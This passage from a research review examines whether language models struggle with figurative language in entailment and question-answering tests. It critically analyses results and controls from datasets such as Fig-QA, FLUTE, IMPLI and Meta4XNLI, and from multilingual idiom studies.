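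### Fig-QA

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduced Fig-QA, a larger test made of deliberately unusual comparisons. Sravanthi and colleagues later tried their small model on it. Crowd workers wrote 10,256 usable sentences in pairs that begin alike but have opposite meanings. For example, "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" means she was committed, and the same sentence with "plywood" means she was not. The model sees one sentence and chooses between the two meanings.

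Both sentences in a pair have the same two answer choices, so a model that ignores the comparison and always picks the more plausible answer gets exactly half right. This removes the clue that hypothesis-only models use in older datasets.

Liu and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and other entailment data but not on Fig-QA. It scored 50.47% with its normal three labels, and 66.32% when they made it choose the meaning with the higher entailment score relative to contradiction. Forcing a choice added 16 points without adding any knowledge, so some of the mistakes under the normal labels were probably cases where the model scored the right meaning higher but did not label it an entailment. Even so, about a third of its forced choices were wrong, while ten volunteers, half of them non-native speakers of English, averaged 94.42%.

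After training on Fig-QA itself, RoBERTa reached 90.32%. It got both sentences right in 80.4% of the pairs, compared with 89.7% for people.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the test sentences by the kind of knowledge they require. A sentence can belong to more than one category. These are the scores in percent, with RoBERTa trained on Fig-QA:

| Knowledge needed | Example | Share of test set | RoBERTa | People | Gap |
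|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A mattress as comfortable as a cloud, or as rocks | 68.4 | 91.2 | 95.4 | 4.2 |
| Visual | An argument with the clarity of crystal, or of marine fog | 14.7 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 2.4 |
| Social | As embarrassed as a child who forgot homework, or who got an A | 27.6 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 4.4 |
| Cultural | As disastrous as the 1981 musical *Cats*, or as the 2019 film | 16.6 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 6.3 |

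RoBERTa did best on the visual comparisons, the opposite of what the 2021 team's explanation predicts. This evidence is indirect, because this RoBERTa model had been trained on thousands of similar sentences, and there are no separate figures for the model trained only on entailment data. But if a model lacked visual knowledge, training on other comparisons should not have helped it much with new visual ones.

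Models do seem to fail on cultural comparisons because they lack world knowledge. Training raised the score of Curie, a version of GPT-3, by between 11 and 14 points on the object, visual and social comparisons but by less than 5 on the cultural ones. Curie's category scores are all higher than its overall score, which is hard to explain, so only the differences between them are very informative. Knowing how audiences received *Cats* doesn't help with the next cultural reference. Object comparisons may depend more on a general skill, or on facts the model already had.

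The mistakes also suggest that missing facts aren't the problem for most of the test. People's mistakes often involved rare words or cultural references they didn't know. Of the 64 sentences that people got wrong, the trained Curie got 13 wrong (20%), which is about its error rate on the whole test. The sentences that were hard for people were therefore no harder than usual for the model. It also made mistakes that a lack of knowledge can't explain, such as deciding that a ball described as "a big red sun" was small.

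Some of the errors look like word association. "The girl was as bubbly as still water" means she was bland, but a reader who goes by "bubbly" alone would think she was lively. People made some of these errors too.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

If missing facts cause the mistakes, giving a model the facts should correct them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried this on FLUTE in *Just-DREAM-about-it*. They used DREAM, an existing program that takes a described scene and generates its likely consequence, the emotions and motives of the people in it, and a relevant social norm. They ran it separately on the premise and the hypothesis and added its output to both.

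An MNLI-trained RoBERTa with no training on FLUTE scored 73.9% on 1,507 pairs without elaborations, 77.4% with the emotions added, and 79.3% with all four kinds of elaboration. The total gain of 5.4 points, or about 80 pairs, is the clearest support for the missing-knowledge explanation from an ordinary entailment model.

However, about two thirds of the gain came from the emotions alone, and these may have worked as a shortcut. In one pair, the premise is about lying in a field of green grass and the hypothesis about lying "in fields of gold". After DREAM added to both that the speaker is happy, a model trained on FLUTE changed its answer from contradiction to the correct label, entailment. A model can get this label by matching "happy" with "happy", without knowing anything about grass or gold. Such matching would work especially well on FLUTE's sarcastic pairs, where a cheerful tone already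 indicates the label.

DREAM's elaborations also stopped helping once a model had trained on FLUTE. A version of T5 that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned scored 94.7% on the official test without elaborations and between 92.3% and 94.7% with them. The training may have taught the model the knowledge that DREAM supplied, or it may have taught it to use clues in the data that made that knowledge unnecessary.

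Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz (2021), in *It's not Rocket Science*, gave models knowledge for a different task. They took short passages from novels, each ending in an idiom or simile, and had crowd workers write one plausible and one implausible next sentence for each passage. The model has to choose the plausible one. In one passage, a boy admits he earned a thousand dollars for losing a fight on purpose, and a gangster laughs, "That's chicken feed."

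They copied two strategies that language learners use on idioms they don't know. The first is to guess from the context, so one model received generated inferences about the narrator's needs, intentions and feelings. The second is to think about the literal words, so another received generated facts about those, such as the properties of a whirlpool for "like a psychic whirlpool". These are the accuracies in percent:

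| Model | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the task | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| With inferences about the story | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| With facts about the literal words | 83.5 | 80.6 |
| People | 92.0 | 95.0 |

Adding facts improved scores by at most 1.5 points on idioms and 0.2 points on similes. The gain on idioms passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. The gap between RoBERTa and people on similes was almost 15 points, so the added facts closed almost none of it.

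Extra knowledge helped much more when a model had to write the continuation itself. Judges found 60% of GPT-2's simile continuations plausible, and 76% when it also received facts about the literal words. For idioms, inferences about the story raised the figure from 56% to 68%, while facts about the literal words lowered it to 48%, as one might expect, since an idiom's meaning doesn't come from its words. Each figure comes from only 50 passages, so the 16-point gain for similes is eight passages. But in a separate comparison on 75 similes, the judges preferred the version with facts 46.7% of the time and plain GPT-2 18.6%. The extra facts may help less in the choosing task because the written options already reveal much of what a simile means.

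A small gain doesn't show that knowledge was irrelevant, because the supplied facts were often poor. COMET, the program that generated the facts about literal words, is a language model. For "up for grabs" it produced the useful fact that a grab can hold on to something, but also the useless one that a grab desires to make money.

He et al. instead built the knowledge into the model during training, by treating the shared property as a link between the topic and the vehicle. They report a gain of 8.58% on their simile questions. Training the models to fill in hidden properties alone added about 0.8 to 5.7 points, depending on the model, so some of the gain may come from practice with similes.

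### Cultural knowledge

Comparisons from other cultures are a stronger test of world knowledge, since English text contains less about them. For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers of seven languages to write pairs in the style of Fig-QA, and the writers drew on local foods, plants, gods and films. A reader needs to know that neem is a bitter herb to understand that food "as sweet as neem" is not sweet. Only six objects (sky, ant, ocean, fire, sun and day) appeared in all seven languages and English.

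They trained multilingual models on the English pairs and tested them on the other languages. A low score could mean that the model reads the language badly or that it doesn't know the things mentioned. To separate the two, they machine-translated the test sentences into English and tested again. They attributed any improvement to language, and the remaining gap from the English score to a shift in concepts. The table shows results for the largest model, XLM-R-large, which scored 81.5% on English. It had no pretraining in Yoruba, the seventh language.

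| Language | Original (%) | Translated into English (%) | Recovered by translation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 77.5 | −0.6 | 4.0 |
| Hindi | 67.6 | 67.8 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Javanese | 60.9 | 68.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Sundanese | 60.4 | 70.1 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Swahili | 58.2 | 75.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Kannada | 58.1 | 63.7 | 5.6 | 17.8 |

Swahili speakers' comparisons overlapped most with English ones, and translation closed most of the models' performance gap on Swahili. For the other languages, translation closed less than half of the gap. This suggests that a lack of world knowledge may explain part of what remained.

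But the remaining gap also includes every translation error, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge. Across the languages, 15.5% of the examples went from right to wrong after translation, about as large as the gaps the method is meant to explain. XLM-R-large scored 61.68% on the examples that annotators had marked as needing cultural knowledge and 63.99% overall. That two-point difference is much too small if culture is the main problem, though the annotators may have regarded their own culture as common sense and marked too few examples.

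Idioms allow a cleaner test because researchers can give the model the meaning. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. They asked large language models to pick each idiom's figurative meaning from four options, first with no context and then with an example of the idiom in use and its meaning in English. On the 12 languages with the least available text, the added information raised Gemma-3 27B's accuracy from 67.3% to 91.2% and GPT-5.2's from 84.0% to 95.6%.

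The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this gain, which is many times larger than the gains from generated facts. But the gain is also close to guaranteed, since a model that has the English meaning only needs to find the option that matches it. Still, the experiment shows that the weaker models lacked the meanings of many of these idioms.

Not knowing an idiom explained only some of the errors, though. When the models had to decide from context whether a phrase was figurative or literal, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning for 86.7% of the figurative uses in those 12 languages but only 58.9% of the literal ones. Someone who reads "kick the bucket" as "die" in a sentence about a mop and a bucket has the cultural knowledge but applies it in the wrong place. RoBERTa may have made the same mistake on IMPLI's literal sentences.

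Almheiri and colleagues tested native speakers in nine languages, and in eight of them the speakers did better than the best models. One of the larger gaps was in Moroccan Arabic, where people scored 89% and the best model 65%.

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) studied the same dialect in more detail. One expression translates word for word as "There is dough in his belly" and means that someone is evasive or hiding something. The researchers gave models a choice between a literal and a figurative English translation for 423 isolated expressions and 1,801 sentences.

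With no examples, GPT-4.1 chose the figurative translation for 60.8% of the isolated Darija expressions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 39.5%. After six worked examples, they scored 95.9% and 97.1%, though Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 50%. The test excluded every expression used in the examples, so the examples must have shown the models which kind of answer was wanted rather than taught them the expressions. The high scores don't prove that the models already knew the expressions, because a sentence about dough in a belly looks like a literal translation even to someone who knows no Darija.

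Translation is harder because the model has to come up with the meaning itself. R'baiti and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4.1's translations by hand and found that 57 were correct and 43 translated an expression literally. GPT-4.1's average score for conveying the intended meaning rose from 3.13 to 3.82 out of 5 when the expression came inside a sentence. Context can make up for some missing knowledge, but many of these expressions can't be guessed from one short sentence.

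## Are figurative pairs harder than literal pairs?

The explanations so far assume that figurative wording makes a pair harder, but few of the tests checked this. The 2021 test, for example, had no comparable literal pairs.

Researchers can get literal pairs for comparison in two ways. They can compare the metaphorical pairs in a dataset with the other pairs in it. This takes little work, but the two groups contain different sentences, which may differ in length, subject or grammar. Or they can rewrite each figurative sentence literally and ask the same question about it. This is a better control if the rewriting changes only the figure of speech, but it usually changes other things too.

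### Metaphors in the first entailment challenges

In 2008, Agerri searched the data from the first two public entailment challenges for pairs whose label depended on a metaphor, and found ten in the first and nine in the second. Several teams had released their systems' answers, so Agerri could compare each system's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the whole test.

The seven sets of answers from the first challenge were right on 55.5% to 58.6% of all pairs. Six of them were right on only one to four of the ten metaphor pairs, and the seventh was right on six. All ten sets from the second challenge did worse on the metaphor pairs than on all pairs. Five of them got only one of the nine metaphor pairs right, and the best system overall, which was right on 75.4% of all pairs, got four. Agerri reports that the drop in accuracy on metaphors was statistically significant for 12 of the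 17 sets.

The 17 results are not independent, because all the systems in each challenge answered the same nine or ten pairs. If those pairs were hard for reasons other than figurative language, every system would have done badly. The samples are also so small that two more correct answers would have raised the best system's score on the metaphors from 44% to 67%.

Systems that didn't understand the metaphors and simply guessed should have got about half the pairs right. These systems got only one in ten right, so something must have biased them toward the wrong answer. Six of the seven sets of answers accepted that "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France" entails "Lyon is the capital of France". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a system that counts shared words would accept it too. Agerri thought that the mistake might have more to do with the adjective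 than with metaphor. A literal pair with the same structure, such as "Turin is the former capital of Italy" and "Turin is the capital of Italy", might well have led the same systems to the same mistake.

### Yes/no questions about reviews

In *Does the “most sinfully decadent cake ever” taste good?*, Rakshit and Flanigan (2023) compared figurative passages with literal versions of the same passages. They collected 500 figurative and 500 literal passages from Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, and wrote a yes/no question about each. They also rewrote every figurative passage literally by hand and kept its question. Answering "Did the cake taste good?" is close to textual entailment, because the model has to decide whether the review implies that it did.

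Two annotators checked 50 of the figurative passages and agreed in 49 cases that the question could not be answered without understanding the figure of speech. Rakshit and Flanigan then tested a RoBERTa-base model that they had trained on 9,427 yes/no questions from an existing dataset. They also tested ChatGPT, giving it a few worked examples. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Reviews | Figurative passages | Same passages, rewritten literally | Other passages, literal from the start |
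|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Amazon | 83.4 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| RoBERTa | Yelp | 66.8 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| ChatGPT | Amazon | 92.6 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| ChatGPT | Yelp | 80.6 | 83.3 | 88.7 |

Rewriting the figurative reviews in literal language raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 10 points on Amazon and 23 on Yelp, bringing it level with its accuracy on ordinary literal reviews. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that figurative wording itself lowers accuracy.

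Some of the gain may have other causes, because the rewriting changed more than the figures of speech. One review says an album, "like almost everything Krush has released, slays", and the question is "Is the album good?" The literal version says the album "is really good", which repeats the word "good" from the question. The literal version of another review, about a supposedly French restaurant, corrects several grammatical mistakes. RoBERTa might have gained a few points from the shared words and cleaner grammar alone.

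On Yelp, ChatGPT scored 8.1 points lower on the figurative passages than on the ordinary literal ones. Rewriting the figurative passages to remove the figures of speech recovered only 2.7 points, so about two thirds of the gap remained.

It is also unclear how many questions RoBERTa's scores cover. *FigurativeQA* (Rakshit and Flanigan, 2022) reported the same experiment on an earlier version of the dataset with 400 questions. All six RoBERTa scores in the two papers match to within 0.2 of a point, although the Yelp groups grew from 100 questions each to 350. Such close agreement is unlikely after that much change, so the 2023 paper may repeat the older figures. If it does, the Amazon comparison rests on 100 figurative and 100 literal questions, and sampling error could move a 10-point gap by up to nine points either way. The Yelp gap is too large for an error of that size to erase.

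### Metaphors in naturally written pairs

Agerri later returned to the 2008 question with far more data. In *Meta4XNLI*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2024) marked the metaphors in 9,990 existing entailment pairs. Three quarters come from XNLI, a test set that follows MNLI's design and draws on the same ten kinds of English text. Human translators had put it into 14 other languages, including Spanish. The rest come from esXNLI, whose premises came from Spanish newspapers, magazines and other sources and were translated into English.

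The premises and their metaphors come from everyday writing, unlike the metaphors that experts made for the 2021 test. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, as they had for MNLI.

A native Spanish-speaking linguist did most of the annotation. Under the guidelines, a word is a metaphor if it has a more basic meaning, usually a more concrete one, that contrasts with its meaning in the sentence but helps explain it. For each pair with a metaphor, the linguist then decided whether a reader has to understand the metaphor to choose the label.

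In one pair, the premise "You are very outgoing and open with the fans" entails that "you" have a really good relationship with the fans. Understanding "open" matters for the label. In another, a speaker says there is no need to "rummage" in a topic unless the listener wants "us" to sink, and the hypothesis is that there is a way to make them sink. The linguist set this pair aside because its label depends on the sinking, not the rummaging.

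This produced three groups:

- 1,247 pairs (12.5%) contain a metaphor that matters to the label.
- 1,735 pairs (17.4%) contain a metaphor that doesn't matter to it.
- 7,008 pairs (70.2%) contain no metaphor.

A second annotator independently labelled 1,000 of the Spanish pairs. The two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 on which metaphors matter. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.64 is reasonable but leaves many disputed pairs.

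### A gap of about two points

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri then tested two multilingual entailment models: XLM-RoBERTa-large, a relative of RoBERTa, and mDeBERTa-base, a smaller model of a similar type. Both had been fine-tuned on MNLI, in English for the English test and in Spanish for the Spanish one. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, on pairs whose metaphor matters and on pairs without a metaphor. A positive gap means the literal pairs were easier.

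| Source and language | Metaphor pairs | mDeBERTa, metaphor | mDeBERTa, literal | Gap | XLM-RoBERTa, metaphor | XLM-RoBERTa, literal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI development, English | 289 | 86.85 | 87.72 | 0.9 | 86.50 | 89.15 | 2.7 |
| XNLI test, English | 580 | 85.02 | 87.74 | 2.7 | 86.40 | 88.04 | 1.6 |
| esXNLI, English | 378 | 74.60 | 76.39 | 1.8 | 74.33 | 76.77 | 2.4 |
| XNLI development, Spanish | 289 | 85.12 | 85.39 | 0.3 | 86.85 | 86.36 | −0.5 |
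| XNLI test, Spanish | 580 | 82.27 | 85.40 | 3.1 | 85.20 | 84.80 | −0.4 |
| esXNLI, Spanish | 378 | 78.31 | 79.17 | 0.9 | 77.78 | 80.05 | 2.3 |

The literal pairs were easier in ten of the twelve comparisons, including all six in English. But the gaps are small, and so are the metaphor groups. If a model's true accuracy on some kind of pair is p, its score on n such pairs will typically be off by about

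√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 2.0 points for the 289 metaphor pairs in XNLI's development set, 1.5 for the 580 in its test set and 2.2 for the 378 in esXNLI. The literal groups are much larger and add little error. A gap has to be about twice the combined error to be clearly distinguishable from chance, or roughly 4 points on XNLI's development pairs, 3 on its test pairs and 5 on esXNLI. None of the twelve gaps is that large. The closest is mDeBERTa's 3.1 points on the Spanish test pairs, where the threshold is 3.3.

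Pooling the three English groups reduces the margin of error to about 2.2 points either way, and each model then shows a gap of about 2 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be close to zero or as large as 4 points. The agreement between the models adds little evidence, because both answered the same pairs. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri write that performance "notably decreases" when a metaphor affects the inference, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

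The source of the text affected scores much more than metaphor did. In English, both models scored about 11 points lower on literal pairs from esXNLI than on those from XNLI's test set. The researchers suggest this is because esXNLI comes from kinds of text that MNLI doesn't cover.

Even a gap of 2 points might not be due to metaphor. Long sentences have more room for a metaphor, so the metaphor pairs may be longer on average, and nobody matched the groups for length or subject. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also left out the pairs whose metaphor doesn't matter to the inference, because they were unsure how much the metaphor affected them. Those pairs would have been a useful control. If the models had scored as badly on them as on the pairs whose metaphor does matter, the cause would have to be something other than interpreting the metaphor.

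Translation could also have hidden part of the gap in English. The linguist marked the pairs in Spanish, and the researchers transferred the marks to the English versions. One Spanish sentence calls the relationship between two radio stations "tormentosa" (stormy), but the English version calls it "difficult". Conversely, the English phrase "heavy users" is literal in Spanish, "los usuarios más exigentes" (the most demanding users). Some English pairs are therefore in the wrong group, which tends to make the two groups' scores more alike. The researchers recommend re-examining the English pairs.

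They also prompted three large language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with and without worked examples. The models did worse on metaphor pairs in 15 of 18 English comparisons. One score, 49.19% for Qwen on esXNLI's English metaphor pairs, looks like an error in the run or the table, because the same model scored 73.10% on those pairs with a shorter prompt.

Some of the remaining gaps may come from translation. On esXNLI, GPT-4o scored 5 to 6 points lower on metaphor pairs than on literal pairs in the English translation, but 1 to 3 points lower in the original Spanish. If the metaphors themselves caused the gap, it should have been about as large in Spanish.

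### Training with and without metaphors

In a second experiment, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri asked whether the models did worse because they had seen too few metaphors in training. They trained mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa on Meta4XNLI's own training pairs, once with only the 4,481 literal pairs and once with 796 metaphor pairs added. They tested each version on 251 metaphor pairs and 1,403 literal ones, and averaged five runs. The scores are accuracies in percent:

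| Model and language | Trained on literal pairs: metaphor test | Trained on literal pairs: literal test | Trained on both: metaphor test | Trained on both: literal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, English | 73.86 | 75.65 | 75.78 | 78.09 |
| mDeBERTa, Spanish | 73.38 | 73.89 | 72.83 | 75.92 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, English | 77.21 | 78.50 | 76.73 | 79.31 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Spanish | 75.61 | 77.13 | 76.57 | 79.23 |

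Adding metaphors to the training set helped more on the literal test than on the metaphor test, which is not what we would expect if lack of exposure were the problem. Literal scores rose in all four cases, by nearly 2 points on average. Metaphor scores rose by only half a point on average, and two of the four fell. The average gap between the two tests widened from 1.3 points to 2.7. The extra pairs probably helped as any extra training data would, since they made the training set 18% larger.

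The changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. With 251 metaphor pairs, a score can easily be off by 2 or 3 points, and repeated runs in English varied by about as much. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from seeing metaphors, and 796 pairs is not many, but it doesn't support the idea that the models' problem was a lack of exposure.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also looked at 30 of XLM-RoBERTa's errors from each setup and found no feature that the errors shared.

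### Metaphors against machine-written paraphrases

In 2025, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri used the other kind of control, literal versions of the same sentences. They asked Command R+, a large language model, to rewrite every metaphorical sentence from five datasets without metaphors or idioms while keeping its meaning. Each pair kept its original label. The datasets were the 2021 metaphor set, IMPLI, Fig-QA, FLUTE and Meta4XNLI. In the first four, people or a language model had written most of the pairs specifically for the dataset.

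They tested seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using two-way labels and five versions of the prompt. The main prompt described the task in some detail and gave two worked examples. They called it "chain-of-thought", a term for prompts that get a model to reason step by step, although it asked only for "yes" or "no".

With this prompt, the models did better on the original metaphors than on the literal paraphrases in 28 of 35 comparisons. All seven exceptions involved Fig-QA or FLUTE, and most involved the smaller models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, which had the best average score. Edit distance is the average between premise and hypothesis, and length is the average number of tokens per sentence.

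| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy, metaphor (%) | Accuracy, paraphrase (%) | Edit distance, metaphor | Edit distance, paraphrase | Length, metaphor | Length, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 metaphors | 613 | 95.43 | 88.58 | 6.07 | 24.22 | 7.33 | 8.1 |
| IMPLI | 668 | 95.04 | 87.57 | 12.37 | 35.21 | 9.1 | 9.66 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.47 | 88.63 | 101.44 | 108.42 | 16.02 | 16.73 |
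| FLUTE | 248 | 87.50 | 86.69 | 23.6 | 37.2 | 8.74 | 9.93 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.24 | 80.57 | 27.31 | 36.32 | 7 | 7.58 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that word overlap and sentence length affect the models' performance more than metaphor does. Comparisons within each of the five datasets fit this conclusion, since the paraphrases are always longer, share less wording with the other sentence and get lower scores. Accuracy also tends to fall more where the paraphrasing added more edit distance. It fell 7.5 points on IMPLI, where the distance rose by 23 characters, and 1.8 points on Meta4XNLI, where it rose by 7. FLUTE is an exception, as accuracy fell only 0.8 points although the distance rose by 14 characters.

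Comparisons between datasets fit less well with the idea that overlap and length matter most. Meta4XNLI has by far the largest edit distance and the longest sentences, so it should have the lowest score, but Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. This is partly because the baselines differ. Always answering "not-entailment" would score about 68% on Meta4XNLI but only about 50% on Fig-QA. Qwen closed about the same share of the gap between the baseline and 100% on all three datasets, 70% to 75%. Even equal results are hard to explain by overlap and length, since Meta4XNLI's edit distance is about four times the others'.

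Edit distance is also a poor way to compare overlap between datasets, because it grows with sentence length. Turning a 20-word premise into a 10-word hypothesis takes dozens of character deletions even if every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. Dividing the distance by the average length gives about 0.8 characters per token for the 2021 metaphors, 1.4 for IMPLI, 2.7 for FLUTE, 3.9 for Fig-QA and 6.3 for Meta4XNLI. Accuracy falls steadily across the first four datasets, then rises for Meta4XNLI.

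Meta4XNLI may be easier simply because a model can judge more than half of its test pairs without understanding a metaphor. The test split contains 251 pairs whose metaphor matters and 348 whose metaphor doesn't. The 2025 comparison seems to have included both groups, since it used 598 pairs, one fewer than the total.

### How overlap could help

High overlap between premise and hypothesis doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using a shortcut. Qwen scored 95.43% on the 2021 metaphor set. A model that accepted every hypothesis resembling its premise, as models did on HANS, would score only about 50% on that set.

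Overlap could help in a more legitimate way, by making it clear what the model has to judge. In one pair from the 2021 set, the model must decide whether "The company released him after many years of service" entails that the company "fired" him. Everything else in the two sentences is the same, so the model only has to decide whether "released" means "fired" here. If the whole premise were paraphrased, the model would have more to compare and more chances to go wrong. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would help show whether overlap was a shortcut or an aid, but Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri don't report them.

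### Faults in the paraphrases

The literal paraphrases may also have scored lower because some of them were bad. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri examined pairs that Qwen judged correctly with the metaphor and wrongly with the paraphrase. They found three kinds of problem but don't say how common each was:

- **Metaphors that remained.** "Her mind is a steel trap" became "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", in which "sharp" is still a metaphor.
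- **Changes in the correct label.** "She was Chanel's muse" became a sentence saying that she had worked as a model for Chanel. The hypothesis was that she was Chanel's muse, which no longer follows. Qwen said so and was marked wrong.
- **Less overlap.** "They felt it rising" became a statement that they "experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". Qwen then accepted the hypothesis that they had felt the carpet rising.

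Only the last of these supports the explanation based on surface features. The first two mean that the "literal" version was not literal, or had the wrong label. This also matters for the pattern within datasets, because a paraphrase that changes more of the wording has a larger edit distance and more chances to alter the meaning.

The net drop in accuracy also hides changes in both directions. The first column of the next table comes from the researchers' count, and the second is calculated from that count and the accuracies.

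| Dataset | Right with the metaphor, wrong with the paraphrase | Wrong with the metaphor, right with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 metaphors | 57 | 15 |
| IMPLI | 77 | 27 |
| Fig-QA | 193 | 91 |
| Meta4XNLI | 35 | 24 |
| FLUTE | 13 | 11 |

The differences on Meta4XNLI and FLUTE could easily be due to chance, while those on the other three datasets are too large for that. In those three, the original metaphors also had an advantage that the researchers didn't test. The datasets had been public for at least two years when Qwen2.5 came out, so its training data could have included some of the original pairs, but not the paraphrases that Command R+ wrote later.

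Nobody checked the paraphrases systematically, so the number of faulty ones is unknown. Rakshit and Flanigan did check the literal versions that ChatGPT wrote for their study of reviews. They judged 92% correct for Amazon and 88% for Yelp, using a strict standard that also rejected versions that kept some figurative wording. If Command R+ made mistakes at a similar rate, about one paraphrase in ten would be faulty. Qwen's scores never dropped by more than 7.5 points, so these errors could account for much of the drop.

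In the 2022 version of the review study, Rakshit and Flanigan replaced the figurative passages with literal versions written either by GPT-3 or by hand. GPT-3's versions raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.1 points on Amazon and 6.7 on Yelp, while the hand-written versions raised it by 10.1 and 23.2. GPT-3's versions produced less than a third of the gain, so those results alone would greatly understate how much figurative wording matters.

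Even GPT-3's versions made the task easier, while Command R+'s paraphrases made it harder. One likely reason is that both studies changed the word overlap along with the figure of speech, but in opposite directions. Replacing "slays" with "really good" brings a review closer to the question "Is the album good?", whereas paraphrasing a metaphor in the 2021 set moves it away from a hypothesis that originally differed from it by one word.

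## Does training on figurative examples remove the failure?

MNLI contains few figurative pairs, and models may fail on such pairs only for that reason. If so, adding figurative pairs to the training data should fix the problem, even for phrases that are not in that data. Results on new phrases matter because a model can learn that "kick the bucket" means "die" without getting any better at other idioms.

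When Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri added 796 metaphor pairs to a training set, scores on metaphors barely changed, but those metaphors were already hardly more difficult than literal pairs. Idioms leave much more room for improvement, since RoBERTa-large wrongly labeled more than half of IMPLI's non-entailed idiom pairs as entailment.

### Adding idioms to MNLI

Stowe and colleagues divided IMPLI's idiom pairs into ten groups, keeping all the pairs for any one idiom in the same group. They held back one group for testing and added the others to MNLI step by step, fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on each mixture. Some mixtures added only entailed pairs, and others only non-entailed ones. They expected poor results on the held-back idioms, because nobody can work out an idiom's meaning from its words.

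The gains were small, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs levelled off only slightly above chance. Stowe and colleagues concluded that language models are "inherently limited" in representing some kinds of figurative language.

That conclusion goes too far. About 80% of the non-entailed idiom pairs use invented definitions, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth". Someone who doesn't know the phrase might well accept that definition, and learning a hundred other idioms wouldn't help. For these pairs, the experiment mostly shows that one idiom's meaning can't be learned from another's.

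Training could more plausibly have helped with literal uses. To reject "Pour in trouble" as a reading of "Pour in the soup", a model has to detect that the sentence is about actual soup, and it could learn to do this from other idioms. But there are only 886 such pairs, and Stowe and colleagues don't report the effect of training on them separately.

The number of added pairs probably wasn't the main problem. Nine of the ten groups together contain about 22,000 pairs, or 5% of the mixture with MNLI, and McCoy and colleagues fixed BERT's failures on HANS with a similar number. But their test pairs came from the same templates as the added ones, whereas a new idiom can have little in common with the training idioms.

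### Fixed and flexible idioms

Some idioms lose their figurative meaning when rearranged. "The bucket that John kicked" no longer means that John died, but "the beans that Martha spilled" can still be secrets. Linguists attribute the difference to whether the idiom's parts have meanings of their own. In "spill the beans", spilling stands for revealing and the beans for information, but in "kick the bucket", nothing in the meaning "die" corresponds to the bucket.

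Stowe and colleagues expected fixed idioms to be easier, because a model can memorise a phrase that never changes. They measured an idiom's flexibility as the percentage of its occurrences in the test data that differ from its standard form, and compared this with RoBERTa-base's accuracy on that idiom.

An idiom's flexibility made no difference on the entailed pairs or the invented definitions. On the literal sentences, the model did slightly better with more flexible idioms (r = 0.188, p = 0.016), the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that RoBERTa memorises one figurative meaning for each fixed phrase and ignores that the words can be used literally, whereas it has no such fixed meaning for a more flexible idiom and relies more on the context.

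This is a reasonable guess based on weak evidence. A correlation of 0.188 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the rankings. This was also one of three such tests, and the result only just meets the p-value threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three tests would require.

The grammar of the sentences offers another explanation. Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stands to Reason* that in many idiom datasets the literal uses differ in form from the figurative ones, so a model can tell them apart without understanding the context. Flexible idioms might provide more of these clues. DICE, one of the datasets they used, removes these clues by keeping the phrase identical in both uses, but Stowe and colleagues had no such control.

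### Building FLUTE

*FLUTE*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, provides roughly 9,000 figurative training pairs, each with a sentence explaining its label. For example, "He ran slowly" contradicts "He ran like an olympic sprinter", and the explanation is that Olympic sprinters run extremely fast. The premise is literal and the hypothesis figurative, the reverse of the order in IMPLI and the 2021 test. The dataset has no neutral pairs.

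| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1,339 | 2,678 |
| Similes | 750 | 750 |
| Metaphors | 750 | 750 |
| Idioms | 1,000 | 1,000 |

GPT-3 wrote most of the literal sentences. For a simile such as "like a steam sauna", the researchers gave GPT-3 the property "hot and moist" and asked for a literal paraphrase, then for a version with the opposite meaning. They also took 108 similes from Fig-QA, mostly ironic ones such as "sharp as a pillow", that an entailment-trained RoBERTa had handled especially badly.

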